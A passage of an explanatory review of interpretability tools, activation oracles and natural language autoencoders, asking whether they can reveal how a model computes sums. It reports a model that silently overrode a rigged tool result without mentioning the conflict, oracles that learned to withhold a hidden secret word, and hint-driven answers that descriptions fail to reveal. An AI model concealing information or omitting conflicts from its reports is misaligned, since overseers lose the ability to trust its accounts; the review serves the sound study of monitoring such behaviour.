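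The oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each saved activation. Early in the oracle's own processing, the software changes the vector at each placeholder from h to

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

where v is the saved activation and the bars mean length. The addition has the direction of v but the length of h, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar scale.

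Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds. Some are questions about hidden instructions that the target model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest are requests for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations. The correct answer always comes from the text, so the researchers know it. None of the examples is about how the target model worked something out.

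The oracles nevertheless generalised to some quite different problems. In one test, an oracle had to name a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never write. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. This is evidence that oracles can find information that isn't in the text. But the secret word is something the model represents, so the test doesn't show whether oracles can describe what a model does with its representations, such as carrying the one.

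### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor R tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average squared error

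L = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the reconstruction error and L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Both models start as copies of the target. An untrained copy produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the group first trained both on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude passages that broke off partway, without the activations, and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. This stage brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

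Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that led to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from the same texts. The scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the summaries, scores also rose but the text became garbled.

This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They advise reading the descriptions for themes. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning.

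The descriptions can be informative when used that way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the model's activations. Claude then ended its rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

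One of their cases comes closest to repeating the addition study on a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends with 91" already active while Claude read the problem. These features resemble the last-digit pathway in the older model. The case doesn't show how Opus 4.6 arrived at 91, or whether it also made a rough estimate.

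Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their descriptions show what an activation contains at one point but currently give no insight into "the algorithms a model implements".

### Training from false descriptions

If the verbaliser's first lessons come from Claude's guesses, it matters how far later training corrects them. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, summarises an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Researchers trained one autoencoder from ordinary summaries and another from descriptions that Claude had made false on purpose:

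| Starting descriptions | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt the activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of the claims in its descriptions were implausible. A claim counted as plausible if a language model judged it true of the text, since nobody knows the correct account of the computation. The false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may provide much of the information needed to rebuild the activations.

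The experiment covered only one small model and used a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did far better on plausibility. About 64% of its claims about themes were right, as were 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet it explained less of the variance (0.61). The reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to whether a description is true.

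Denamganaï proves a general version of this point, which is easy to apply to algorithm names. If the verbaliser swapped "carries the one" and "estimates the size" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using the text, every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a human reader would get the wrong algorithm. Such a swap is unlikely in practice because the Claude-written summaries initially give the words their usual meanings, but the objective does not reward keeping them.

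### What the verbaliser can work out for itself

A verbaliser can take the same shortcut as the simulators that did a network's task themselves. It could recover "36+59" from the activation at the "=" sign, do the sum, and then describe how sums are usually done.

This problem already affects easier tests. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared verbalisers with models that received only the original input, and on some tasks the activations seemed to add nothing. According to Denamganaï's summary, the study also found that verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all their quantitative tests, and they use those tests only to compare autoencoders.

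*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a similar problem in the released oracles for Qwen3. Most of their training involved predicting nearby tokens, so they can answer by paraphrasing the surrounding text ("text inversion"). Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when prompted for specifics, they gave confident but made-up answers.

Denamganaï measured how much detail survives in the descriptions. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of a conversation, then up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. A second language model had to find the true account using either the autoencoder's description or the transcript. Its score was the share of false versions that it ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half. Some of the false versions are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï also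 gave the judge a description from an unrelated conversation and used that score as the floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was 26%. With the transcript, the gain was over 99% for both models. The descriptions did much better when the judge only had to match an account to one of several conversations. They evidently keep the subject of a conversation but lose most of the detail that distinguishes a true account from a similar false one. "Column addition with a carry" and "a rough estimate plus the last digit" are similar in this way, since both describe adding the same two numbers.

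### Confidence and silence

An oracle could still be useful if there were a way to tell when to trust its answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this with four oracles on the secret-word task, where they were right between 17% and 65% of the time. The confidence that oracles stated as a number was not a useful guide to whether they were right. For Qwen3.6-27B, average stated confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

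Two other methods worked better. One is to ask the oracle the same question 20 times and count how often it gives its most common answer. The other is to list the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities the oracle gives them. This second method improved both the accuracy and the confidence estimates.

Neither method transfers easily to algorithm names. All twenty samples would be "column addition" if the oracle gave that answer for any sum. With a list of candidates, the oracle's probabilities add up to 100% even if none of the names is right. This would happen if a researcher offered "column addition", "lookup table" and "rotation on a circle" for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses none of the three. Torrielli and colleagues could check the confidence scores because they knew the secret word in every model. To do the same for algorithms, researchers would first need a set of models whose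 methods they know.

An oracle's omissions are also unreliable. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from versions of Qwen3-8B that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, an oracle trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. The word could still be decoded from the third oracle's activations, so that oracle had the information but had learned not to report it. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret. An oracle's failure to mention a carry is therefore weak evidence that the target has none.

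### Tests where the computation is known

Most of these studies test whether a verbaliser can report content, such as a topic, a secret word or a user's language. A few use computations that researchers partly understand. Denamganaï describes a benchmark built on intermediate results in Qwen3.6-27B. To complete "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is", the model presumably has to represent iron before it writes "Fe". Autoencoders often mentioned such hidden steps, although nearly every description also contained a claim that the context contradicts. But anyone who reads the prompt can work out "iron", so a verbaliser could too. "Iron" is also still content, and reporting it doesn't explain how the model got there from 26.

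Denamganaï's second experiment comes closer to testing a claim about the process, namely whether a hint caused the model's answer. In one example, a model answers B to a multiple-choice question without a hint. When the prompt adds that a professor favours D, the model switches to D, so the hint caused the answer. When the professor favours B instead, the model stays with B, so the hint made no difference. The two transcripts with hints look alike, and only comparing them with the run without a hint can distinguish the two cases.

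The activations contained the information. On one set of questions, a linear probe ranked a hint-driven case above a control 73% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 87% for Gemma 3 12B, where chance is 50%. But none of the autoencoders' descriptions, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. Judges who read them gained at most 8% over the floor. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, but Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text", and a direct question might have worked better. Denamganaï also examined only one token position, just before the answer. jaisood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, reports a less complete failure, in which the descriptions can mention an influence but don't indicate whether it changed the outcome.

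A search found no study in which a verbaliser was used to name an arithmetic procedure and the name was checked against a known mechanism. The most obvious model to test is Claude 3.5 Haiku, because both Karvonen's and Fraser-Taliente's groups trained verbalisers for it. One could give the verbaliser Haiku's activation at the "=" sign of "36+59=" and see whether the description mentions a number near 92 or a last digit of 5. The verbaliser might, however, recover the problem from the activation and solve it itself. To rule this out, one could first replace the feature for the last digits 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2. The last digit in the description should then change to 3 if the description is based on Haiku's own computation, but would stay 5 if the verbaliser solved the recovered problem.

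Llama 3.1 8B is another good case because it answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14. Nothing in the question suggests 14, so a verbaliser that reported it would provide information that a reader of the prompt would probably miss.

Both tests still concern intermediate results. To test whether a verbaliser names the right procedure, researchers would need two models that give the same answers by different known methods, and would then check whether the verbaliser's descriptions differ in the right way. The tiny networks with known programs that Khan's group used for its agents can't be used here, because these verbalisers start as copies of the model they describe, and a network that only counts the letter x can't write English. Someone would have to train a full language model to add by a known method, then confirm with interchange interventions that it does.
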